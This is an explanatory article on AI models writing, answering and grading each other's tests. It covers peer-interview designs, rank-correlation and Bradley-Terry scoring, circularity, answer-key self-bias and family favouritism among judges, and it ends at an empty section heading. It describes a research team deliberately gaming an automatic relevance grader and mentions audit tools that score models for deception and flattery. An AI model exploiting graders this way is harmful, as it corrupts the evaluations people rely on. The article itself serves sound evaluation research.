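# Having AI models write and grade each other's tests: peer interviews, agreement scores and circularity

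## Background: how a model can set and mark a test

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers, customers and regulators compare these programs by testing them, usually on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions and correct answers. Since about 2022, researchers have increasingly used language models to write the questions, mark the answers, or both. In the most automated version, a group of models test one another with no human marker.

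An evaluation of this kind involves five jobs: writing the questions, writing the answer key, answering the questions, judging the answers, and combining the grades into a score or ranking. The answer key contains the reference answers the judge uses. The candidate is the model under evaluation. The judge grades each answer or picks the better of two. A model that writes the questions and any follow-ups is the interviewer, and it may also be the judge. Ground truth is the correct answer, established by something other than the models under test. The answer key is only an attempt at ground truth, and a key written by a model may be wrong.

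Suppose a test asks which element makes up the largest share of the Earth's crust. The answer is oxygen, with silicon second. If a geologist writes the question and the key and marks the answers, the candidate is the only model involved. If a second model grades from the geologist's key, marking takes less human work, and the geologist can still catch bad grades by rereading a sample. But if that model also writes the key and puts "silicon", a candidate that answers oxygen loses the mark and one that shares the misconception gains it, even though the grader followed its key perfectly. Flan-T5, an early Google model, made a similar mistake in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (Bai, Ying and colleagues, 2023), calling silicon the most abundant element on Earth when GPT-4 questioned it.

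Once a model also chooses the questions, the exam omits any topic the model lacks the knowledge to ask about, and the gap isn't visible in the marks. The last job people hand over is combining the answers, with the majority answer replacing the answer key. If five models answer a question and three wrongly say silicon, the two that were right are marked wrong and look like the weaker candidates.

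### Why people hand the work over

One reason is that benchmarks become less useful as models improve. In *Intelligence Testing*, a 2023 interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Schiefer, Bowman knew of no test that still left room for improvement, tracked real usefulness and allowed comparison between companies. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer differ by more than the measurement error. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. By this measure, 29 showed high or very high saturation.

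Model-written questions might help keep benchmarks from saturating, because a model can produce new ones on demand, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly. Their data give less support to having models write the questions. The fully synthetic benchmarks in the sample had low saturation, but they were also young. Among benchmarks of comparable age, those curated by experts were less saturated.

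Leakage is a more direct threat. Test questions are on the web, which goes into training data, so the candidate may already have seen them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a check on four public base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers gave each model a benchmark question and let it go on writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next questions from the same test set, in order, with their reference answers, and in one case it reproduced a typing error from the original. By this check it had memorised 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first of the four models to last. That correction is harsh because the model could presumably have solved some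 of those problems unaided, so its real score is probably somewhere in between. Newly written questions avoid most of this problem, though an interviewer that has memorised HumanEval may well reproduce questions from it.

Human raters are also expensive. Bowman guessed in 2023 that the firm supplying Anthropic's raters had to pay them over $20 an hour to choose between chat replies, and marking specialist work costs more. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, traced the effect on research practice across 3,334 papers about text generation. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used a model as judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation, and only 16% of that year's papers checked a model judge against people. Yang and colleagues used models to read the papers and compared them with human readers on a sample of 110, where they agreed 95% of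 the time on whether a paper used a model judge. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) shows a similar pattern in 67 papers on measuring how uncertain a model is. In 61 of them, an automated judge, not always a language model, decided which answers were correct, and 14 of those 61 validated the judge against human judgements.

The remaining reason is that some tasks have few or no competent markers. Bowman's example was a model that proposes new compounds to test against cancer, for reasons too subtle for its users to assess. The case for a model judge is weakest here, because if no person can mark the answer, a model may not be able to either, and nobody can find out by checking a sample. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present a tool in which models write scenarios, act them out with the candidate and judge the result. They recommend it for testing behaviours such as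 flattery and deception, but call it less suitable for deciding whether complex mathematics is right or code works, because the judge may not be capable enough.

### The first experiments

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues had models write 154 sets of test questions, many about a model's opinions and tendencies. They paid people to check the quality of the questions.

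The following year, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write 10,000 questions across 1,000 domains, write follow-ups when a candidate answered correctly, and grade the answers. They combined these roles because GPT-4 had got 18 of 100 judgements wrong in a pilot where it marked answers to somebody else's questions, which they put down mainly to gaps in its knowledge. A model that writes its own questions can keep to subjects it can answer correctly, and human experts who checked 100 of GPT-4's answers to its own questions found all of them correct. But an exam limited to those subjects cannot reward a candidate for knowledge that GPT-4 lacks. The test was also easy. ChatGPT earned full marks on 99.3% of the questions and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on 96.5%, so the test was close to saturated when it was published. To reduce the bias of a single examiner, Bai and colleagues also tried "peer-examination",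 in which several models took turns as examiner and then voted.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could replace people in choosing the better of two answers. People still wrote the 80 questions of its test, MT-Bench. GPT-4 agreed with human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

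Both ideas are now in routine use. Anthropic has run Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, an "auditor" model simulates situations for the candidate and a judge model scores the transcripts for misbehaviour. In May, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic had passed development to an independent non-profit so that others would see the results as neutral. Whoever runs Petri still has to choose an auditor and a judge, and most of the candidates worth testing are related to some of the models worth choosing. Other systems, such as League of LLMs, have the candidates examine each other.

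### Where circularity gets in

A score is circular when it depends on the abilities, tastes or mistakes of the same models it is supposed to measure. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for a loop in which the evaluator's output enters the system being evaluated, and lists this loop alongside twelve related faults.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, produced the effect on purpose. They took the search systems entered in a 2024 competition at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. They then used UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to rate how relevant a passage is to a query, both to reorder every system's results and to score them. UMBRELA scored twelve systems above 0.95 out of 1, while human assessors scored the same twelve between 0.68 and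 0.72. The reordering had improved the systems by the human scores too. So UMBRELA was good at finding relevant passages but could not accurately score systems that had used it to find them.

Circularity can enter a test in five ways, and the choice of questions is the easiest to overlook. *SHELF* (2026) cites a warning from Gill and colleagues, who had a model write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests. The new versions met the annotation guidelines but were easier for models than the human-written originals. The ranking stays the same if a test is easier for every candidate by the same amount, but not if it is easiest for the model that wrote it, an effect that later researchers have measured. Filtering questions can also distort the ranking. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) describes an exam generator that discards a question template when the expected gap between test-taking models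 reverses. Its developers argue that this doesn't affect the ranking of other models, which is plausible, but the filter does build the expected order into the test for the models it uses.

A model can also affect the results through the answer key. If a model wrote the key, a candidate gets no credit for knowing better than that model. Soboroff, quoted by Dietz and colleagues, calls such a model "a ceiling on performance". Grading is the third way a model can affect the results. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) points out that the same model often both writes a text and scores it, sometimes without anyone planning it, and judges tend to rate their own answers above equally good ones from elsewhere.

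Combining grades from several models averages out their individual quirks only when those quirks differ. If three models on a panel of five make the same mistake about silicon, they outvote the other two, and adding another model with the same training as those three does not correct the error.

Training links between judge and candidate are the hardest to see because they leave no trace in the test itself. A developer may train the candidate on the judge's output, or adjust the candidate until the judge approves. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes an example of the second case, a system that writes school test items and was improved against the scores of one model judge. The paper concedes that some of the gains may come from that judge's idiosyncrasies. Other competent judges agreed only weakly with that judge, and no better with one another, so the system had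 no firm standard of quality to converge on.

A system can exploit an automatic grader without copying it exactly. Clarke and Dietz report that one team at the TREC competition set out to show how easily this could be done. It ranked passages by GPT-4o's judgements, using an older published prompt, and its entry placed 5th under UMBRELA's automatic scoring but 28th under human assessment. Using one family of models for judging and another for everything else reduces the risk, but Dietz and colleagues warn that some bias may remain because different developers train on much of the same text.

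### Comparing rankings and building them

To find out whether a model-made ranking can stand in for a human one, researchers use rank correlation. The two common versions both run from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite ones. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of candidates. If d is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order, and there are no ties, then

τ = 1 − 2d

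Spearman's rho works from how far each candidate moves. If candidate i shifts by mᵢ places between the rankings, and there are n candidates without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ mᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose people rank four candidates A, B, C, D and a model judge ranks them A, C, B, D. One of the six pairs is swapped, so tau is 0.67. Two candidates have each moved one place, so rho is 0.80. Rho is usually higher than tau for the same rankings, so a rho from one paper can't be compared directly with a tau from another.

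A high overall correlation can also hide disagreement about the best systems. UMBRELA's ranking of the original TREC systems had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking, but Clarke and Dietz found a tau of only 0.51 among the 20 best systems, which means the two rankings ordered about 24% of the pairs differently. The overall figure is higher because poor systems are easy to rank. After the circular reordering, tau among the top five was −0.40, meaning the tool and the human assessors disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs. The exact value is unreliable because it comes from only five systems and 27 human-marked queries, but the correlation was weakest among the top systems, where a developer claiming a new best system would need it most. Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the scores themselves are accurate, so a judge that scored every system 0.25 too high would still get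 a perfect tau.

The other tool builds a ranking in the first place. In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Because judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, Zheng and colleagues asked twice, with the order reversed, and counted a win only if the verdict held both times. The Bradley–Terry model turns a pile of such wins and losses into one strength rating per candidate. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

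P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Two candidates of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the stronger candidate a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. Only the gaps matter, since adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction. Two candidates that never met can still be rated on the same scale through opponents they have in common, which greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed.

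The formula assumes that every candidate has a single strength and that the judge's choices reflect it. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model judge may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C, and no set of strengths can reproduce such preferences. Favouritism, however, does not show up as a poor fit. If a judge picks a related model's answer in 60 of 100 comparisons between equally good answers, the formula gives a strength gap of about 0.4 and fits the data perfectly.

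Pairwise agreement is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer or the same verdict. Unlike pairwise comparison, it has no winner. Two candidates that both answer "silicon" count the same as two that both answer "oxygen", whichever answer is correct. The 80% that Zheng and colleagues reported is the agreement between GPT-4's verdicts and people's, where each verdict was a pairwise comparison. With ties left out, two judges choosing at random would agree half the time, so the baseline for that figure is 50%.

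## Running a peer interview step by step

A peer interview follows roughly the same order in every design. Someone sets the domain and the rules, a model writes or adapts the questions, the candidates answer, an interviewer may ask follow-up questions, judges grade the answers, and a formula turns the grades into a ranking.

Four published designs differ in who asks the questions and who judges the answers. *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) uses one model to rework benchmark questions, give feedback on wrong answers and ask follow-ups. In *AUTO-ARENA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two candidates question each other and a committee of models judges them. In *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), every model sets questions, answers the others' questions and grades the results. In *SKATE, A SCALABLE TOURNAMENT EVAL* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025),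 models challenge one another to predict what a piece of code will output, and a computer runs the code to check the predictions, so no judges are needed.

| Design | Who writes the questions | Source of the answer key | Who grades | How grades become a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-an-Interviewer (Kim and colleagues) | GPT-4o, from benchmark questions | The benchmark's solution | GPT-4o | Share correct after each attempt |
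| Auto-Arena (Zhao and colleagues) | An examiner model, then the candidates | A judge's own answer, for maths, coding and reasoning only | Five model judges | Bradley–Terry scores |
| League of LLMs (Guo and colleagues) | Each model in turn | The question-setter's solution | Every model except the answer's author | Total points |
| SKATE (Gould and colleagues) | Each model in turn | Running the code | A computer | TrueSkill ratings |

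### Fixing the domain and the rules

Guo and colleagues chose mathematics and programming, where an answer is usually right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues cover eight kinds of request, from role play to coding, because people use chat assistants for all of them. Covering a wide range is closer to real use, but many requests, such as their sample request for a travel blog about Hawaii, have no correct answer, so the ranking depends more on the judges' taste.

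SKATE has the narrowest domain, since its only task is predicting a program's output. Gould and colleagues point out that many other tasks, such as counting the letters in a word or following a chess game, can be written as programs. But the model is still being tested on working through a program without running it. A candidate that could run code would get everything right, so the rules have to specify which tools are allowed.

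The rules also fix each League of LLMs run at eight questions. A run cost about $1.87 in mathematics and $3.29 in programming. Five runs gave 40 questions per domain, which is not many for ranking eight models, and at those prices the experiment could have been many times larger. Follow-ups cost more than single answers but still much less than human work. Kim and colleagues put the cost of one round of their interview at about 7 cents, compared with 1 cent for a model judge that reads a single answer and $2.44 for a person.

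The rules should also limit the length of answers, since judges tend to favour longer ones. Zhao and colleagues cap each answer at 300 or 400 words, depending on the kind of request, and cut off anything beyond that.

### Writing or adapting the questions

The main reason to start from an existing benchmark is that people have already checked its solutions. Adapting the questions is meant to address the main risk, which is that the candidate has seen them. For MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o replace numbers with unknowns or leave out details. For DepthQA, a set of science questions with long answers, GPT-4o wrote a new question that the same reference text could answer.

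To test whether this works, they trained a small open model, OLMoE, on the MATH test questions. It then scored 84% on the original questions and 8% on the adapted versions. A copy trained on other questions from the same benchmark scored 10% and 5%. Adaptation therefore removed nearly all of the gain from training on the test questions. It also halved the score of the copy trained on other questions, which suggests that the adapted questions were harder or of lower quality.

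Some were worse. One MATH problem asks for the product abc, given that

√(104√6 + 468√10 + 144√15 + 2006) = a√2 + b√3 + c√5

with a, b and c positive integers. GPT-4o replaced all four numbers under the root with letters, which left nothing to calculate with. The candidate, Llama 3.1 70B, guessed that a, b and c were all 1, and solved the problem only once it had the numbers. This was not a slip by GPT-4o, because its instructions told it to remove information that the problem couldn't be solved without. A first-attempt score on these questions therefore understates what a candidate can do, and some of the later improvement comes from getting the missing numbers back.

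Newly written questions avoid the leaked originals but don't come with checked solutions. In League of LLMs, the setter picks a mathematical problem it considers among the hardest, names the principle that makes it hard, then invents and solves a new problem based on that principle. On average, about 5% of the five-word sequences in the new problems also appeared in three well-known mathematics benchmarks. At least three people checked each question and its answer key, and they found none that were unsolvable or inconsistent.

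Novel wording can hide a familiar problem. Guo and colleagues present a question by Gemini 2.5 Pro as professional-level work. It defines aₙ as +1 if the base-3 digits of n add up to an even number and −1 if they add up to an odd number. The task is to find the value at s = 0 of the function that extends the series Σ aₙ/nˢ. Every power of 3 is odd, so a number and its base-3 digit sum are always both odd or both even. The signs therefore alternate −1, +1, −1, +1, and the answer is −1/2, a textbook result. Gemini's answer key instead gives an expression containing an infinite sum. The expression equals −1/2, but a judge comparing it with a candidate's "−1/2" would have to work that out. The human checkers were right that the problem was solvable and consistent, but a problem can meet that standard without having a usable key.

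SKATE produces new questions with reliable answer keys. A model acting as setter writes a short program and nine wrong options, and has three tries to produce a valid question. The program must run without error and differ enough from the setter's earlier programs, as measured by a text similarity score. The setter doesn't need to know the answer, because running the program produces it. At first, three of the six models in the main experiment set questions they mostly couldn't answer themselves.

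This avoids the limit that a model-written answer key places on candidates. Gould and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 questions set by four weaker models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5). The questions distinguished between the two Sonnet models, and the ranking barely changed when those models also set questions. This was a small test of one skill, and a weakness shared by all the setters could still go unexamined. Setters also tended to do best on their own questions when they could answer them at all.

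### Asking and following up

In the simplest version, each candidate sees only the question and answers once. An interviewer can also give feedback by pointing out a fault in a wrong answer so that the candidate can try again, or follow up with a new question.

In Kim and colleagues' design, the interviewer grades the first answer, gives a hint if the answer is wrong, and repeats this up to a set limit. Then it asks a follow-up question. After a correct solution, it asks the candidate to justify a step. After a failure, it asks about the concept that seems to be missing. On factual questions, it asks about something the answer left out.

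The cleanest figures come from 316 reasoning problems in a benchmark called MINT, which Kim and colleagues left unadapted. These are the shares of problems solved:

| Candidate | First attempt | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65% | 76% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 67% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47% | 64% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 22% | 30% | 34% |
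| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 16% | 39% | 51% |

Feedback mostly narrows the gaps between the top four without changing their order, but the bottom two swap places by a wide margin. The first column is the right ranking for someone who wants an answer without having to step in, and the last column is right for someone who will correct the model.

Follow-ups also expose correct answers that the candidate cannot explain. GPT-4o answered 96% of the follow-ups on MINT problems it had solved, while DeepSeek-Math answered 42% of the follow-ups on those it had solved. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because each candidate faces questions about its own solution. Kim and colleagues recommend follow-ups more for diagnosing a model than for ranking it.

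A follow-up question is less useful if it ignores the first answer. MT-Bench fixes its second questions in advance, and some refer back to the first answer ("explain the third example"), which makes no sense if the candidate gave no examples. Qwen2.5-Math scored 2.7 out of 10 on the fixed second questions and 4.9 when GPT-4o wrote second questions to suit Qwen's answers. Part of that gain may be because the tailored questions were easier.

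The extra turns make scores steadier in some subjects and less steady in others. Over repeated interviews on factual questions, the standard deviation of the score fell from 2.4 percentage points at the first attempt to 1.2 at the third. On MATH it rose from 3.6 to 5.8, because hints only occasionally helped a candidate solve a hard problem.

In Auto-Arena, an examiner model supplies the opening question and the candidates write the follow-ups. Candidate A answers the opening question, candidate B criticises the answer and asks a follow-up designed to expose a weakness, and A replies. They swap roles for the second round, and in the third they cross-examine each other. Each can see everything the other writes except its private planning.

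One opening question was how many distinct ways the letters of LETTER can be arranged. Yi-34B-Chat miscounted the repeated letters and got the factorials wrong. Claude 3 Haiku identified both mistakes and then asked about BANANA, in which one letter appears three times. Yi got the factorials wrong again, which suggests a gap in its ability rather than the carelessness that could have explained a single wrong answer.

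Zhao and colleagues measured the benefit of the debates by comparing their ranking of nine models with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Spearman's rho was 0.92 with the debates and 0.87 when the judges saw only the opening answers. With nine models, that difference equals three swaps between neighbours in the ranking, so it is only weak evidence that debates help, though it is decent evidence that they don't hurt.

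One drawback of debates is that a candidate's performance depends on its opponent. In a role-play exchange, Claude 3 Haiku began with a plain answer, then picked up the speaking style Command R+ had used. Against a duller opponent, it might have stayed plain and scored worse.

### Giving the interviewer the solution

An interviewer can have a verified solution, one written by a model, or none. A verified solution should help most with errors caused by a lack of knowledge, which made up most of GPT-4's errors in Bai and colleagues' pilot.

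Interviewers make mistakes even with a verified solution. Kim and colleagues gave their interviewers the benchmark's solution, and human reviewers accepted 86% of GPT-4o's feedback and 94% of its follow-ups. In the rejected cases, GPT-4o criticised correct steps, repeated itself, or treated the reference method as the only valid one. An interviewer without a solution couldn't make the last mistake. Reviewers accepted 58% of feedback and 62% of follow-ups from Llama 3.1 8B, which had the same kind of material, so giving a weak model a solution does not make it a competent interviewer.

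The other risk is that the interviewer gives the solution away. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues) uses 55 programming tasks, each split into requirements that depend on one another. The researchers wrote reference solutions and gave them to an interviewer, which hinted at what the candidate's code was missing. According to a model judge, the reference solutions met 92.6% of the requirements. Experts rated GPT-4.1-mini's hints 4.3 out of 5 on average.

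Well-rated hints helped some candidates and left others worse off than no hints. With GPT-4.1-mini as interviewer, the average share of requirements met rose from 51% to 59% for o4-mini and from 47% to 54% for GPT-4o-mini, and barely changed for o3-mini. It fell from 55% to 46% for GPT-4.1-mini itself and from 35% to 7% for GPT-3.5, partly because GPT-3.5 lost track of earlier corrections and failed to reproduce complete programs.

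The improvements were largest on requirements about datasets and the software environment, probably because hints can supply the details a candidate needs. One hint printed by Rontogiannis and colleagues names the exact dataset, the configuration and the function to call, "as shown in the reference solution". A candidate that copies these details into its program has followed an instruction correctly but hasn't found its own mistake.

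Neither of these studies tested the same interviewer without its solution, so they don't show how much the solution helps. The closest test is in League of LLMs, where Guo and colleagues removed the reference answer from the judges' instructions and found that the final rankings stayed largely the same. The judges may have been able to tell good answers from bad without help, or they may not have relied on the reference answer, which another model wrote, even when they had it.

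On this evidence, a verified solution is worth having for grading, where the only risk is that the grader misreads it. Using it for feedback needs more care because the hints may reveal parts of the solution. The evaluator should report results from the first attempt, before any hints, separately and read a sample of the hints to see what they reveal.

### Grading the answers

In League of LLMs, each of the eight models sets one question, and the other seven answer it. Each answer then gets seven grades, one from every model except its author, including the model that set the question. One run therefore produces 8 × 7 × 7 = 392 grades, and five runs produce 1,960 in each domain.

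In mathematics, the judges rank the answers from best to worst instead of giving marks. The Borda rule, a voting method, converts positions into points, from 6 for first place down to 0 for seventh. Only the setter ranks all seven answers. The other judges must leave out their own, so they rank six, and the published averages are consistent with those six earning 6 points down to 1.

Ranking removes differences in strictness, because harsh and lenient judges give out the same total number of points. But it also forces the setter to separate answers that may be equally good. If all seven answers are correct, the setter still has to give one of them zero points, and style is likely to decide which. For programming, Guo and colleagues used marks out of 100 for qualities such as correctness, speed and readability. Marks show how far apart two answers are, but some judges may mark more strictly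 than others. The judges assessed the code by reading it, though running it would have shown whether it was correct.

Barring models from grading themselves removes the most direct opportunity for self-preference, but a judge can still favour models from its own family. Auto-Arena also excludes any judge from the same family as either candidate, so GPT-4 cannot judge a debate that involves GPT-3.5. This rule keeps some of the best judges out of some debates.

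Auto-Arena's committee consists of the five highest-ranked models still eligible. The initial ranking is based on scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and later rankings come from the tournament itself. Because the committee's judgments produce the next ranking, an early error in a model's favour also gives that model more votes.

Each judge first reaches a verdict alone, then reads the others' verdicts and may revise its own before the majority decides. Discussion raised agreement between pairs of judges from 53% to 64%, close to the 67% that Zhao and colleagues report for human judges on MT-Bench. The increase could come from better arguments or from judges conforming to the majority. The ranking also moved closer to human votes, with rho rising from 0.88 to 0.92, but with nine models that is equivalent to only two swaps between adjacent models in the ranking.

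In SKATE, a candidate chooses between the correct output and three of the nine wrong ones, so there is no judge to persuade or please. Because models are sensitive to the order and content of the options, Gould and colleagues repeat each question with new selections of wrong outputs until the estimated chance of a correct answer is stable to within about 5 percentage points.

### Turning the grades into a ranking

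League of LLMs adds up the points to rank the models. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an average of 5.1 out of 6, DeepSeek-R1 second with 4.2 and Qwen2.5-Max last with 1.8. Having every model grade every other becomes a lot of work as the league grows, but much of it seems unnecessary. A random 30% of the comparisons reproduced the full mathematics ranking exactly and the programming ranking closely (rho = 0.93).

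Auto-Arena reduces the number of matches by borrowing the Swiss system from chess, in which each player meets a few opponents of similar standing. With nine models, each needs four opponents instead of eight, and Bradley–Terry scores put all nine on one scale. SKATE uses TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games that gives each model an estimated skill and a margin of uncertainty. An unexpected win shifts the estimate, while an expected one mainly narrows the margin.

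When every model in a league sets questions, the models can also be ranked as question-setters. In the programming league, Guo and colleagues compared how well each model solved the others' questions with how poorly the others did on its questions. Strong solvers did not always set hard questions. o3-mini was the second-best solver but set some of the easiest questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong at both.

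The comparison is slightly unfair because models don't answer their own questions. Gemini, the best solver, answers Qwen2.5-Max's questions but not its own. Going by the overall averages, that alone would make Gemini's questions look about 5 points harder than Qwen's. It would also make o3-mini's questions look a little harder than average, so the finding that they were easy still holds. Low scores don't necessarily mean that a model writes good questions, since confusing wording or a faulty answer key also lowers scores.

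The paper's best-known result, from the same data, is that the three OpenAI models gave one another's programming answers an average score of 79.9 and other models' answers 70.9. Guo and colleagues note that this 9-point gap may partly reflect OpenAI's models being good at the task.

The published averages can be used to estimate how much of the gap could be family preference. The five judges from outside OpenAI put OpenAI's answers about 7 points ahead of the rest, which leaves roughly 2 of the 9 points as possible family preference. For DeepSeek's two models, the paper reports a gap of only 0.8 points. But the other judges rated DeepSeek's answers nearly 2 points below the rest, so the DeepSeek judges were more generous to their own family by about 2.6 points. By this estimate, the two families behaved much alike, and the raw gap mostly reflects which family wrote better code. With so few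 judges, neither the 2-point nor the 2.6-point difference is firm evidence of favouritism.

### Why a stable ranking can be wrong

Guo and colleagues present stability as a main reason to trust the league. They measure it by top-k consistency, the average overlap between the lists of the k best models. If one top-four list is A, B, C and D and another is A, B, C and E, the overlap is 75%. For mathematics, they report 70.7% at k = 4.

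That overlap is less impressive than it looks, because two top fours picked at random from eight models would overlap by 50% on average. The reported overlap reaches exactly 100% at k = 7, which suggests that the lists held only the seven models that answered a given question. In that case, random picks would overlap by 57% on average. The consistency for first place alone was 43%.

Even if it had been 100%, which would make the league repeatable, the ranking could still be wrong. In the earlier silicon example, the three mistaken models would outvote the other two in every run. Repetition averages out luck, such as an unusually hard question or a careless grade, but it doesn't remove errors that the judges make every time, and those errors make the ranking look more stable. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that models with shared blind spots may make correlated errors.

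The number of grades can also mislead. A statistical test found highly significant differences between the models, but it treated the 1,960 grades as independent evidence. They came from 280 answers to 40 questions, and seven judges reading the same answer will often be right or wrong together. The gap between first and last in mathematics is surely real, but the gaps between neighbours in the middle of the table are much less certain than the test implies.

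A comparison with results the league's judges had no part in bears on whether its rankings are correct. The programming ranking had a rho of 0.93 with LiveCodeBench, which checks code by running it, and 0.81 with HumanEval. The mathematics ranking had a rho of 0.74 with MATH500, and 0.71 with both AIME 2024 (a set of competition problems) and the mathematics votes on Chatbot Arena. The LiveCodeBench result is the most persuasive of these. HumanEval is old and widely leaked, so agreement with it may partly reflect which models memorised it. With only eight models, several could be two or three places away from their benchmark rank and rho could still be 0.71.

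## Why a test favours the model that wrote it

The self-bias of a test is a model's tendency to do better on a test it wrote than its ability warrants. It can appear even when ordinary code marks the answers, so it is a separate problem from a judge's bias towards its own answers. SKATE lets models answer the questions they set, and they tended to do best on programs they had written themselves, provided they could answer them at all. League of LLMs never lets a model answer its own questions.

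A model that writes a test can gain an advantage on it in three ways. It may choose subjects it knows well, phrase the questions in a style it reads easily, or put its own mistakes into the answer key and then repeat them when it takes the test. For instance, a model that wrongly put "silicon" in the key would earn the mark by answering "silicon".

Mistakes in the answer key can produce a large gap between equally able models. Suppose two models would each answer 88 of 100 questions correctly, their mistakes are unrelated, and one of them writes the key. If that model always repeats its answers, it scores 100. The other earns about 77 marks on the 88 questions where the key is right, plus a mark for each of the other 12 on which it makes the same mistake as the key. The gap is about 20 points.

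Real models don't always repeat themselves, but they don't need to. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, prove that models do at least as well on average with their own keys as with each other's. Take one question, and let p_A(y) and p_B(y) be the probabilities that models A and B give the answer y. If A writes the key and later answers afresh, it earns the mark with probability Σ p_A(y)². On a key written by B, the probability is Σ p_A(y)p_B(y). For two models, the average gain from using their own keys is

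½ Σ (p_A(y) − p_B(y))²

which is never negative. If A answers "oxygen" 80% of the time and "silicon" 20%, while B answers "oxygen" 30% and "silicon" 70%, they earn the mark 68% and 58% of the time on their own keys and 38% on each other's. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula. The gain comes entirely from each model resembling itself more than it resembles the other. This is a result about averages, so one model can still do better on somebody else's key. B would score 70% on a key that always said silicon.

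### Separating the three causes

To measure self-bias, Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write tests in mathematics and language understanding and take one another's. Some tests are harder than others, so they compared each model with a reference group on the same test:

relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

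self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-made test

A model that scores 80% on its own test, where the reference models average 64%, has a relative score of 1.25. If it scores 69% on the human-made test, where those models average 60%, its relative score there is 1.15 and its self-bias is 0.10. The human-made tests were MATH and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

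The human-made tests had probably leaked into some models' training data. A statistical check flagged two of the seven models for MATH and four for MMLU-Pro. A leak inflates a model's score on the human-made test, which makes its self-bias look smaller than it is and the other models' self-bias look larger. The figures for individual models are therefore shaky, but the averages are safer because the seven models also served as the reference group. Their relative scores on any test must average 1, so a leak shifts measured bias from one model to another without changing the mean.

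Yuan and colleagues then changed one factor at a time. To test the effect of style, they had the model reword the human-written questions and kept the human answer key. To test subject, they kept the model's own questions but had somebody else reword and answer them. To test the key, they kept the human-written questions but used the model's answers as the key.

| | Mathematics | Language understanding |
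|---|---|---|
| Whole self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Mistakes in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of subject | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The three parts add up to more than the whole, so the percentages here are shares of the parts' sum. Mistakes in the answer key account for 67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, subject for 18% and 11%, and style for 15% and 9%.

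The ordering is probably right, but the exact shares are less certain. The "somebody else" who reworded and answered the questions was o3-mini, an OpenAI model used because human annotators would have cost too much. Two of the seven models that wrote tests were also from OpenAI. The effect of the key was measured on human-written questions, which may be harder for a model than those it would choose to write. If models write better keys for their own questions, as GPT-4 seemed to in Bai and colleagues' experiment, the 0.092 is too high. The keys in this experiment were far from perfect, though, as o3-mini judged only 88% of the answers in the model-written mathematics tests to be correct.

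Studies of search engines have found a similar pattern. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) used GPT-4 and T5, an older Google model, to write search queries, and found little or no advantage for search systems built on the model that wrote the queries. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) examined relevance judgements, which serve as the answer key in this field, and found that systems based on language models scored higher when a language model had supplied the judgements.

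### When the author also grades

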